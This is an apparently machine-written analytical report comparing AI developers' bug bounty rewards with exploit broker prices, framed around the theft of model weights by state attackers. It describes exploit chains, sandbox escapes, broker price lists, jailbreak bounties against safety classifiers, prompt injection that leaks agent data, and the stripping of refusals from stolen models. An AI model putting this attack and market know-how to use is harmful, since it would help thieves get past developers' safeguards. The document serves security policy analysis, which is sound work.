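# Bug bounty payouts and exploit broker prices: whether bounties find the bugs that thieves of AI model weights would use

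## Bugs, exploits, their buyers and the theft of model weights

A bug bounty is an offer by a product's maker or operator to pay outsiders who report security flaws, so that the company can fix them. An exploit broker is a firm that buys working attacks and resells them, mostly to governments, without telling the product's maker. Both rely on people who can find flaws that the maker's own engineers missed, but brokers advertise far larger payments. Developers of large AI models also run bounties, and they have reason to worry that a well-funded thief, possibly a state, will try to copy a trained model. It is hard to judge from bounty and broker prices how much a bounty helps against such a thief, because the two kinds of buyer are paying for different things.

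A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. (Security researchers mostly use "bug" in this narrow sense, though programmers use it for any defect.) A zero-day is a bug that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed yet. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with it.

### One flaw, four stages

Suppose a researcher feeds thousands of malformed images to a web browser and finds one that crashes it, because the browser writes a few bytes beyond the memory set aside for the image. At this stage she has a bug, or a strong suspicion of one. The obvious buyer is the browser's maker, which can pay her a bounty, fix the code and release an update. Hardly anyone else would pay for a crash. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide this stage into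 a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, and an accepted vulnerability, which the maintainer has confirmed.

She then works out how to control which bytes spill over, and writes code that uses them to make the browser run her own instructions. Working code like this, which turns a vulnerability into a usable capability, is called an exploit. The browser's maker may pay more for a report that includes an exploit, since it proves how bad the bug is, and will then issue a fix that makes the exploit useless. A broker, or a company that builds hacking tools for police and spies, wants the exploit to keep working, so it doesn't want the maker to find out about the bug.

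Her exploit still does not get an intruder very far. Modern browsers run web pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with few rights over the rest of the computer, so she needs another bug to get out of it and perhaps one more to gain an administrator's powers. Exploits combined to reach a goal form an exploit chain, and a chain that works without any action by the victim is called zero-click. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives the example of Operation Triangulation, whose operators used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Governments and the firms that supply them are the main customers for chains, although a few makers also pay for complete ones so that they can break them.

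The last stage is access to a target. An attacker sends a link to an employee of a particular company, the exploit chain runs, and the attacker controls the employee's laptop. Some customers pay for this access and never handle the code. According to RAND, NSO Group, an Israeli seller of phone-hacking tools, had an iMessage exploit that for years let all its clients run malware on any iPhone. A compromised laptop may be worth little, though. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks on an AI developer would be, it told them to count an attack only if it brought the intruder closer to the model, which ruled out running code on a random company device with no useful permissions.

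Many flaws never make it through all four stages, so the number of bugs is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a crash may give an attacker no useful control, that useful control may not produce a reliable exploit, and that an exploit that is reliable on a test machine may fail against a hardened target.

### How bounties, brokers and states buy

A company that runs a bounty publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of bug it will pay for, and usually a scale of rewards. A researcher who finds a bug within the scope describes it in enough detail for the company's engineers to reproduce it, and normally agrees to keep it secret while they prepare a fix. The engineers check whether they already knew about the bug and judge how serious it is, and the company pays accordingly. Usually only the first person to report a bug gets paid. According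 to Pesoli and colleagues, the company is buying responsible disclosure and enough evidence to act on. It does not need the attack to be stealthy or to work every time on every version.

An exploit keeps its value to a broker only while the product's maker does not know about it. Brokers such as Crowdfense and Zerodium have published lists of the products they want exploits for and the prices they would pay. The seller supplies a working exploit and gives up the right to report it or sell it to anyone else. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the highest prices go to exploit chains that work remotely, need no action by the victim, escape the sandbox, persist on the device, run reliably on supported versions and carry a low risk of detection. A researcher who has only found a bug and used it to crash the program has met almost none of these conditions. Zerodium claimed to have received more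 than 15,000 submissions in eight years, a figure that RAND repeats, but submissions do not necessarily lead to purchases.

A state can buy from a broker, but it also has sources that no private customer has. Its own staff find bugs. The US National Security Agency reportedly discovered the one behind EternalBlue, an attack on Windows file sharing, years before the public heard of it. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for use. According to RAND, Chinese law requires finders to disclose zero-days to the state before they inform the maker, so the Chinese government probably sees most zero-days reported from China before a patch exists. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a sufficiently capable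 attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report bugs and read everything that arrives. States also reuse their tools and infrastructure. Once an agency has built these, one more attack costs it much less than the price of the exploit, so a broker's price list is a bad guide to what a state spends on any one target.

### Why anyone would steal model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and those sums leave out much of the cost of talent and infrastructure. Running a model of that period cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief still needs some hardware, knowledge of how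 the model is put together and people who understand machine learning, but Nevo considers these minor next to the cost of producing the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. An AI developer can monitor how customers use a model over the internet, cut them off, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief runs the model on his own machines, where the developer can't monitor him or cut him off, and he can remove the refusals with a little further training. In the same interview, Rodriguez and Harris object that a stolen model will soon be out of date. Nevo partly agrees when the concern is competition between countries, though he thinks a theft could still put the thief years ahead of where he would otherwise have been. When the concern is that someone will use a dangerous model to do something terrible, it doesn't matter that the developer has a better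 one a few months later.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by three US agencies that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok by distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Distillation produces an imitation and does not require a bug. The warning is therefore decent evidence of demand for these models' capabilities, but it provides no evidence about break-ins.

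Few cases of weight theft are publicly known, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, an autumn 2026 Reuters report on letters in which US congressman Ro Khanna asked five AI companies for data on attempted thefts. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. With so few public cases, nobody can list the bugs that weight thieves have used. Most of the evidence on prices and on who finds what comes from phones, browsers and other ordinary software, and applying it to AI developers requires some argument.

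### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND sorted attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, because a phrase like "a well-funded attacker" could mean a criminal gang or the Chinese Ministry of State Security. Each level is a rough upper limit on what an operation has available. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

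| Level | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
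| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; an insider has fewer resources but sensitive access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
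| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels describe operations, so one government can appear at several levels. The top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give the highest priority.

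The budgets give a rough idea of which attackers could buy exploits. RAND used a broker's advertised list to put the price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At the top price, one zero-day would cost more than an OC3 group's entire budget, while an OC4 operation could afford four. The OC4 operation may not need to buy any, because its budget excludes exploits and infrastructure the agency already owns. Whether brokers outbid bounties therefore matters mostly for OC4 and OC5, and to a lesser extent for the richer criminal groups.

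RAND also defined five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers with the same number. Bug bounties first appear at level 2, alongside outside security reviews and strong passwords, and remain at every higher level because each level includes the measures below it. From level 3 upwards, RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker may already have zero-days. Bounties are therefore part of the defence against a state, but not the main part.

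### Attacker coverage and the argument from prices

What a bounty does against a particular attacker is a matter of proportion. Attacker coverage is the share of the bugs that this attacker would use which the bounty brings in, and the maker fixes, before the attacker uses them:

attacker coverage = (bugs the attacker would use that were reported and fixed first) ÷ (all bugs the attacker would use)

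Suppose an OC4 group would use ten bugs to reach a developer's weights, and the developer's bounty brought in 40 valid reports last year. If those reports identified three of the ten bugs, and the fixes went out in time, coverage is 3/10, or 30 per cent. If they identified none of the ten, coverage is zero despite the 40 valid reports. The denominator includes bugs in other companies' products, such as the browser on an employee's laptop, which the developer's bounty may exclude. If a state learns of a bug between the report and the fix, it can use the bug before it is fixed, so that bug counts as a miss.

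Even with high coverage, an attacker can still have enough bugs left to steal the weights. RAND observes that defending against someone with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against someone with two. At 90 per cent coverage, the attacker with 50 still has five. Attackers can also use stolen passwords or bribe an employee instead of exploiting bugs, and coverage does not measure those methods.

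Nobody outside the attacker's organisation can count the bugs it would use, so people rely on indirect evidence, and prices are the easiest to find. The usual argument is that bounties pay far less than brokers, so researchers take their best bugs elsewhere. By this reasoning, a clean bounty record, with few or no serious reports, is weak evidence that a developer could withstand a strong attacker.

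The argument works only if the prices are comparable. A bounty pays for a report, while a broker pays for exclusive use of a working exploit, so part of the price gap may be payment for extra work and for silence. Most quoted figures are also advertised maximums, the highest sums a buyer says it will pay. Realised prices, the sums demonstrably paid for a particular report or exploit, are much scarcer.

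Sellers also have to respond to price. A researcher may refuse to deal with brokers at any price, out of conscience or fear of the law, or may know how to find bugs but not how to build an exploit chain. If most bounty hunters are like that, the brokers' money draws few bugs away from bounties, and doubling a bounty would win few bugs back from brokers.

Finally, the bugs that bounty hunters find have to overlap somewhat with the bugs that attackers hold. This link differs from the other two because, if the overlap is close to zero, a clean record is still weak evidence about strong attackers, but the price gap isn't the reason. A developer that raised its rewards to match the brokers' prices would then get more reports but hardly any more coverage of the bugs attackers hold.

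## What bug bounty programs pay

In early 2026 OpenAI was advertising rewards of up to $100,000 for security bugs. Its average payment over the three months to late March was $590.95, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Comparing a broker's price with the maximum reward leads to a very different conclusion from comparing it with the average payment. Other programs have similar gaps, and much of the difference comes from how they handle reports.

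### From report to payment

A researcher submits a written report, often through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies. Reviewers first triage the report, checking that the bug exists and is a security problem, and many reports fail this check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires steps that its staff can repeat and a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the bug does what the report claims. In the first year that Google paid for bugs in its generative AI products, it received over 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to fix or reduce the problem. The rate across Google's other bounties was similar, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Google paid a little over $50,000 for the AI reports, or roughly $360 per report submitted. If it paid only for reports that led to a change, the average award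 was about $2,100.

Reviewers also check whether they already know about the bug. Anthropic pays only for the first report that its staff can fully reproduce, and it pays a single bounty for several bugs with the same underlying cause. When it published these rules in May 2026, it was reworking how Claude Code, its programming tool, asks users for permission to run commands. It warned that it would probably close reports about that mechanism as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude problems that Google already knows about. OpenAI's average of $590.95 covers only bugs that earned a reward, so it overstates what a researcher could expect from an average submission.

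The reviewers then rate the bug's severity. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's standard rating scale but can change the rating and the reward at its sole discretion, depending on how likely the bug is to cause harm and how much. It pays nothing for the lowest class, which is for merely informative reports. When its maximum was $20,000, OpenAI listed $200 to $6,500 as the ordinary range for a bug, so the maximum was about three times the top of that range.

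The rating corresponds to a row in a reward table, and rewards can vary widely between rows. Apple offers up to $10,000 for an attack that starts from a malicious web page and runs code inside Safari's sandbox. The maximum rises to $300,000 if the attack also escapes the sandbox, and to $1 million if it goes on to control the kernel, the core of the operating system. To qualify for $2 million, the researcher must start with only a phone number or email address and reach the kernel without any action by the device's owner. Someone who finds a good browser bug but can't build the rest of the chain can earn at most one-hundredth of the browser maximum.

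The largest advertised sums include bonuses that very few reports could earn. Apple adds 50 per cent for bugs that are new in beta software and 100 per cent for bypassing Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that makes a device harder to attack. Together, these bonuses raise the $2 million reward to $5 million. Apple put the maximum at more than $5 million when it announced these rewards in October 2025, and the excess presumably comes from a further, discretionary bonus. The smallest rewards are far lower. Apple pays $1,000 for some low-impact reports that fit none of its categories, and Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

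### Maximums, averages and totals

Several companies changed their rewards in 2025 and 2026, so the maximums below include dates. The figures per researcher and the Sophos average are totals divided by the number of people or reports.

| Program | Advertised maximum | Typical payment | Total paid and largest known award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $1 million until October 2025; $2 million since November 2025, or over $5 million with bonuses | About $44,000 per researcher, 2020–2025 | Over $35 million, 2020–2025; several awards of $500,000 |
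| Google, all programs | $1.5 million for an attack on a Pixel phone, since spring 2026; $250,000 for one on Chrome, unchanged in spring 2026 | About $23,000 per researcher in 2025 | $17.1 million in 2025; one award of $605,000 in 2022 |
| Google, AI program | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, since October 2025 | – | $350,000 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | – | – | $16.6 million in a year (2024) |
| OpenAI | $20,000 in 2023; $100,000 since March 2025; $172,000 with bonuses since November 2026 | $786 per bug to June 2023; $591 in early 2026 | 417 rewarded bugs by March 2026 |
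| Anthropic | Reportedly $10,000, May 2026 | $100 for some minor reports | – |
| Sophos | $80,000 in 2025 | About $1,100 per report in 2025 | $59,400 in 2025 |
| All programs on HackerOne | Set by each customer | Average $1,090 in 2025; median $500 in 2023 | $81 million in a year (2025) |

Apple has offered some of its largest rewards for attacks that nobody has demonstrated. In October 2025 it said it had never received a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on downloaded software, that needed no action by the user. It now offers $100,000 for one, and $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud, which nobody had demonstrated either. Apple also mentioned awards of $500,000, half its maximum at the time.

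Google's current maximum for Pixel bugs, set in a recent revision, is $1.5 million (Help Net Security, *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*), and its AI program pays up to $30,000 (Mezha, *Google платитиме до $30 000 за виявлення багів у штучному інтелекті*). In 2025 Google paid more than $17 million to 747 people, or about $23,000 each (TechRadar, *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*). One person can submit many reports, so the average per report must be lower, probably much lower. By 2022 Google had paid more than $38 million for 13,000 vulnerabilities, or about $2,900 each (Dark Reading, *Google Expands Bug Bounties to Its Open Source Projects*).

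Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists reports and payments for four invitation-only events that Google held in 2025. They work out to averages ranging from about $4,900 per report in Las Vegas to $12,300 at an event in California on Google's cloud products. These averages are probably higher than Google's usual average, since Google picked the participants.

The very large awards are rare. Google's largest was $605,000, which it paid in 2022 for a major vulnerability affecting Android devices (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). Its highest award in 2024 was $110,000 (MediaPost, *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*). In 2025 it paid $250,000 to researchers who demonstrated complete chains that escaped Chrome's sandbox (SecurityWeek, *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*). So Google does sometimes pay the full advertised price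 for a Chrome chain, but you can't infer much from a few such awards about the other payments that make up the $17.1 million.

Microsoft paid $16.6 million in bounties in one year, according to a SecurityWeek headline, which is close to Google's total. That is evidence of a large program, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary report earns.

The median payout is more useful than the average, because a few big awards can raise the average a lot. The median bug on HackerOne earned $500 in 2023, up from $400 a year earlier, according to Security Affairs. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gives an average of $1,090, up 4 per cent. The figures are for different years, but a year or two of growth at that rate would not explain the gap. Spending is also concentrated in a few programs. Red Hot Cyber's *100 bug researchers, $32 million!* (2025) reports that the top 100 of more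 than 1,950 programs paid $51 million of the $81 million total.

The security company Sophos says it paid $59,400 in bounties in 2025, for a little over 50 reports. That was less than the maximum award it offered for a single bug in its Windows security software, which was $80,000. About 420 researchers took part, so the average participant earned roughly $140.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI opened its program in April 2023, it offered $200 for low-severity findings and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones. In the first days it accepted 14 bugs and paid an average of $1,287.50. Fortune (2023) found that most awards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500. The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* reported that by mid-June OpenAI had accepted 50 bugs and the average had fallen to about $786. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told The Record that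 the small number of prizes didn't surprise him, because OpenAI had few internet-facing systems compared with an old company that had grown by acquisition. He also called the first response "noisy", with many inexperienced participants.

In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty fivefold to $100,000, which its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings". OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by then, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later the total was 417. The average payment in early 2026 was $590.95, about a quarter less than in June 2023. A change in the mix of bugs could explain some of the drop, but there is no sign that the higher maximum had raised ordinary rewards.

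OpenAI said in November 2026 that its old reward for a bug that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click was $6,500, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. That was also the top of the ordinary range when the maximum was $20,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that OpenAI paid $5,000 to a firm called Parameter Labs, which had found a way to read users' private chats. Many ChatGPT users would consider that a very serious bug, but the payment was 5 per cent of the advertised maximum.

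The November 2026 revision changed the ordinary rewards as well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical bugs more than quadrupled on average. A critical bug in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base maximum for an exceptional one is still $100,000, and the higher advertised figure comes from three multipliers:

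$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The factor of 1.30 is for bugs in recently launched features, and one factor of 1.15 is for a high-quality report. The total implies that the other 1.15 is for loyalty, which OpenAI measures in five tiers. The same multipliers raise the $30,000 base to about $51,577, OpenAI's new figure for the account takeover. Clubic notes that OpenAI gave these sums as examples and had not paid them. The average of $590.95 is now an outdated guide to OpenAI's rewards, though even four times that would be only about $2,400.

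Anthropic opened its program to the public in May 2026. It reportedly pays up to $10,000, which would be a tenth of OpenAI's maximum before bonuses and a third of what OpenAI now offers for an ordinary critical bug. OpenAI and Apple pay extra for bugs in new products, but Anthropic counts products in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards.

### Rewards for jailbreaks

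A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak, one that gets the model to answer a whole set of questions about dangerous biology, from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI 2026). Researchers must apply to join the program and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic runs a program for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs. Quinn reports that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for such a jailbreak in 2025.

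Neither company accepts jailbreaks in its security bounty. OpenAI says this is because they are not discrete bugs that its engineers can fix directly. A jailbreak gets an attacker the answer to a forbidden question, but it doesn't copy the model or bring the attacker closer to the machines that store it. The $50,000 reward is therefore not comparable to the price of an exploit that could help someone steal weights.

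OpenAI also runs a public bounty for reports of misuse of its products, which it announced in March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, for example, text planted by an attacker that reliably tricks someone's AI agent into leaking private information. The maximum payout is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Some of these reports resemble ordinary security work, and OpenAI moves reports between the two programs when they are submitted to the wrong one.

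### How AI-written reports changed the rules

Someone with a language model can produce a plausible bug report in minutes, while a reviewer may need far longer to find that the bug doesn't exist. Computing reports that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or low-quality. Small open-source projects were among the first to stop paying for reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended its paid rewards in January 2026. He said the reports put a "high load" on the people handling them and he wanted to reduce the noise. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* reports that curl had received seven AI-generated submissions in sixteen hours.

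Ending the rewards evidently didn't reduce the work enough. The curl project stopped handling vulnerability reports for July 2026, according to a summary of Stenberg's blog post, *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. The submission form and security email address didn't work until 3 August.

HackerOne had a different problem with its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for bugs in open-source software. It stopped taking submissions because AI had sped up the reporting of vulnerabilities beyond what the recipients could sort and fix (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). Real bugs add to such a backlog as much as imaginary ones do. When HackerOne later paid for some of the waiting reports, it cut the rewards for critical bugs by more than 75 per cent (Lyons, *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, 2026), although researchers had done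 the work months earlier, expecting the old rate.

Google tightened its rules in stages. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) described the first change, in March, as a ban on AI-generated submissions to Google's open-source program. Google itself announced a narrower rule requiring stronger proof, such as a test that reproduces the bug.

In the spring Google revised its Android and Chrome rewards. It raised the maximum for a zero-click attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, if the attacker's control persists. For Chrome, it cut the base reward to $500 for a memory-safety bug, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It pays more for bugs that are easy to reach or exploit. Researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* calculated that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of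 their former level.

Google said it wanted short reports with proof because AI had made long write-ups effortless and its own tools could now explain bugs and suggest fixes. On Android, it is prioritizing the kinds of bugs that AI tools have more trouble finding. Google cut rewards for simple bugs and raised them for the hardest exploit chains, which widened the gap between the typical and the maximum reward. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025.

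On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. On its rules page and in a public statement, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program had paid between $100 and $31,337, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. It still accepts supply-chain reports, which concern the way software reaches its users. Google may also accept some product bugs through its cloud bounty, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google has promised an update in early 2027. Intel also suspended its bounty, which had paid up to $100,000 per bug. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that experts suspect AI-written reports were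 the cause, but Intel hasn't confirmed it.

Other operators have kept their programs open and made it harder to submit a worthless report. Under Anthropic's rules, the company may close unverified AI-written reports without payment. HackerOne began requiring researchers to prove their identity in the third quarter of 2026 and now uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates, according to Ng in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, made researchers destroy one unit of the currency for every report they want considered for a bounty. Researchers lose it even if the bug is real but somebody else reported it first. OpenAI instead encourages proof with a 15 per cent bonus for a good demonstration, though Clubic notes that the company did not explicitly present its new rewards as a response to AI-written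 reports.

Apple limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once. If someone repeatedly submits AI findings without checking them, Apple can pause that person's open reports for 180 days, and more than two pauses can lead to removal from the program. These limits can also hold up valid reports. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* describes a report of a Mac bug that ran into the cap. While such a report waits, Apple may not know about the bug, and an attacker who finds it can use it.

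## What exploit brokers and state buyers pay

Exploit brokers rarely disclose purchases, and most publicly known sales came to light through prosecutions, leaked emails or people who talked to journalists. These sales are too few to calculate a typical price, but they show that governments and their suppliers have paid tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for an exploit, and that one broker signed a contract for $2 million.

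### Price lists since 2015

Zerodium became the first broker to publish a full price list in November 2015. It offered $500,000 for an exploit chain that took over an iPhone remotely and $100,000 for an Android equivalent. For a limited time, it offered $1 million for the iPhone chain. By September 2019 it was offering $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $2.5 million for an Android one. Those are its last known prices, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys bugs in other companies' products and reports them to the makers. It competes with brokers for researchers, but it has no obvious reason to misreport their price lists.

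The earlier Zerodium prices, and most of the older sales below, come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which collects figures from court records, leaks, academic papers and the press. AI agents did much of the research for this compilation, and it dates at least one prison sentence four months too early. Figures found only there are therefore less certain than those that also appear in court papers.

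Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, started in 2018 with a budget of $10 million for buying exploits and had raised it to $30 million by 2024. Its 2024 list offers up to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, and TrendAI's survey of price lists public in early 2026 gives the same figure. The survey also includes an offer of up to $9 million for a chain delivered by text message. All the prices in the table are advertised maximums or ranges.

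| Target | Zerodium, November 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 or last known list | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 ($1 million for a limited time) | $2 million, zero-click | $5 million to $7 million, zero-click |
| Android phone, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million, zero-click | $5 million, zero-click |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
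| Windows, zero-click | – | $1 million | $1 million |
| Microsoft Word or Excel | $100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Apache web server | – | $200,000 to $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Escape from a virtual machine to the server hosting it | – | – | $500,000 |
| Administrator's powers on Windows | $50,000 | – | $100,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network equipment | – | – | $100,000 |

A single iPhone exploit chain at the top of Crowdfense's price range would use up 70 per cent of an OC4 operation's budget. Prices depend heavily on how much of the attack the seller supplies. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full Chrome chain on a desktop computer, but $100,000 for an exploit that only gives an intruder administrator's powers on Windows.

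According to the compilation, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) found that the maximum prices brokers publish had grown by about 44 per cent a year, enough to double in a little under two years. The iPhone prices in the table grew more slowly, from $500,000 in late 2015 to $7 million in 2024, or roughly 35 per cent a year, though those two prices come from different brokers. The offer for administrator's powers on Windows rose by only about 8 per cent a year over the same period, and Crowdfense offers no more for a zero-click attack on Windows than Zerodium did.

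An average growth rate therefore describes prices for phone and browser exploits better than prices for office computer exploits. Phones have become harder to break into, which probably explains part of the rise. But a broker can raise a published maximum to get attention, and pays nothing if nobody delivers an exploit.

Exploits for edge devices have the lowest prices in the table. These devices are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for most well-known brands and $50,000 for home routers. It lists some others, including Ivanti and F5, without a price. TrendAI argues that edge-device exploits are underpriced for the access they give, because attackers have used a single one against hundreds of victims. The prices may also be low because these bugs are easier to find.

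$100,000 is a tenth of what an OC3 criminal group can spend on an operation. Crowdfense sells only to institutional clients, but criminals have their own markets. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $60,000 in bitcoin for exclusive rights to an exploit against Fortinet's remote-access software, or half that for a non-exclusive copy. There is no public record of a sale or of whether the exploit worked.

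### Operation Zero, the Gulf and China

The most often quoted offer came from Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg. In September 2023 it raised its prices for some phone exploits to between $200,000 and $20 million, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* on Zero Day, journalist Kim Zetter's news site. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a full chain against the messaging app Telegram, but at most $500,000 for an exploit that needed one click from the victim.

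By August 2025 its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, had reduced the phone offer to $2.5 million, according to the compilation. If so, the $20 million offer lasted less than two years. News coverage still quoted that figure in February 2026, for example The Hacker News' *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker* (2026).

The compilation cites a TechCrunch article for the reduction, but the article's headline is about a different buyer, a new start-up offering $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. So more than one buyer has offered $20 million, though no sale at that price is publicly known. Several of the newer brokers operate in the Gulf. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* names two besides Crowdfense: Special Technology Services, a company in the Emirates that the US government says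 Zelenyuk controls, and Advance Security Solutions, which works from the Emirates and Uzbekistan.

In China, a program called Nvwa also used to publish its prices. TrendAI examined an archived copy of its website and found that Nvwa, like Crowdfense, offered far less for exploits for edge devices than for phones and personal computers. In 2020 Nvwa was also willing to buy bugs that only crash a system, which suggests that it wanted more than tools for spying. Changes in Chinese regulation have since driven most such programs out of public view. Chinese agencies may not need them, since the country's disclosure law already brings them bugs without their having to outbid anyone.

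These lists are too old to show how AI has affected exploit prices. Crowdfense's prices date from 2024 and Operation Zero's from 2025, but most of the AI-assisted reports that led Google and others to change their bounties came in 2026. Brokers may since have cut their prices for simple bugs, as Google did, because they too can now find these bugs for less money.

### Documented sales

In a 2007 paper, *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, the security researcher Charlie Miller described selling a Linux exploit to a US government agency. He had declined $10,000 from another agency. The buyer offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then agreed to pay $50,000 without that condition. The highest offer was eight times the lowest, and much of the exploit's value depended on which version the buyer's targets ran.

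The largest set of sales comes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. Its emails leaked in 2015, and Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team: a zero-day market case study* analyses the company's exploit purchases. Between 2013 and 2015, Hacking Team paid Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian researcher, $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 for three exploits for Flash, a browser plug-in then widely used for video and games. Toropov kept the right to sell each one to other customers.

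Exclusive rights cost more. Hacking Team paid the broker Netragard $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000. Another broker asked $150,000 for an exploit that gave administrator privileges on Windows and accepted $95,000. Hacking Team also agreed to pay about $200,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit chained with an exploit against the operating system's kernel.

These sales provide a check on the compilation's claim that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximums. In its first price list, published a few months after the leak, Zerodium offered $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit and $50,000 for one that gave administrator's powers on an operating system. Hacking Team had paid almost exactly $80,000 and nearly $100,000 for what look like similar exploits. It bought them from middlemen, so the researchers received somewhat less, but a normal commission would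 not close a gap that large. Two sales can't establish a rule, and one of the exploits may have been unusually good, but the sales make it hard to believe that real prices are always well below advertised ones.

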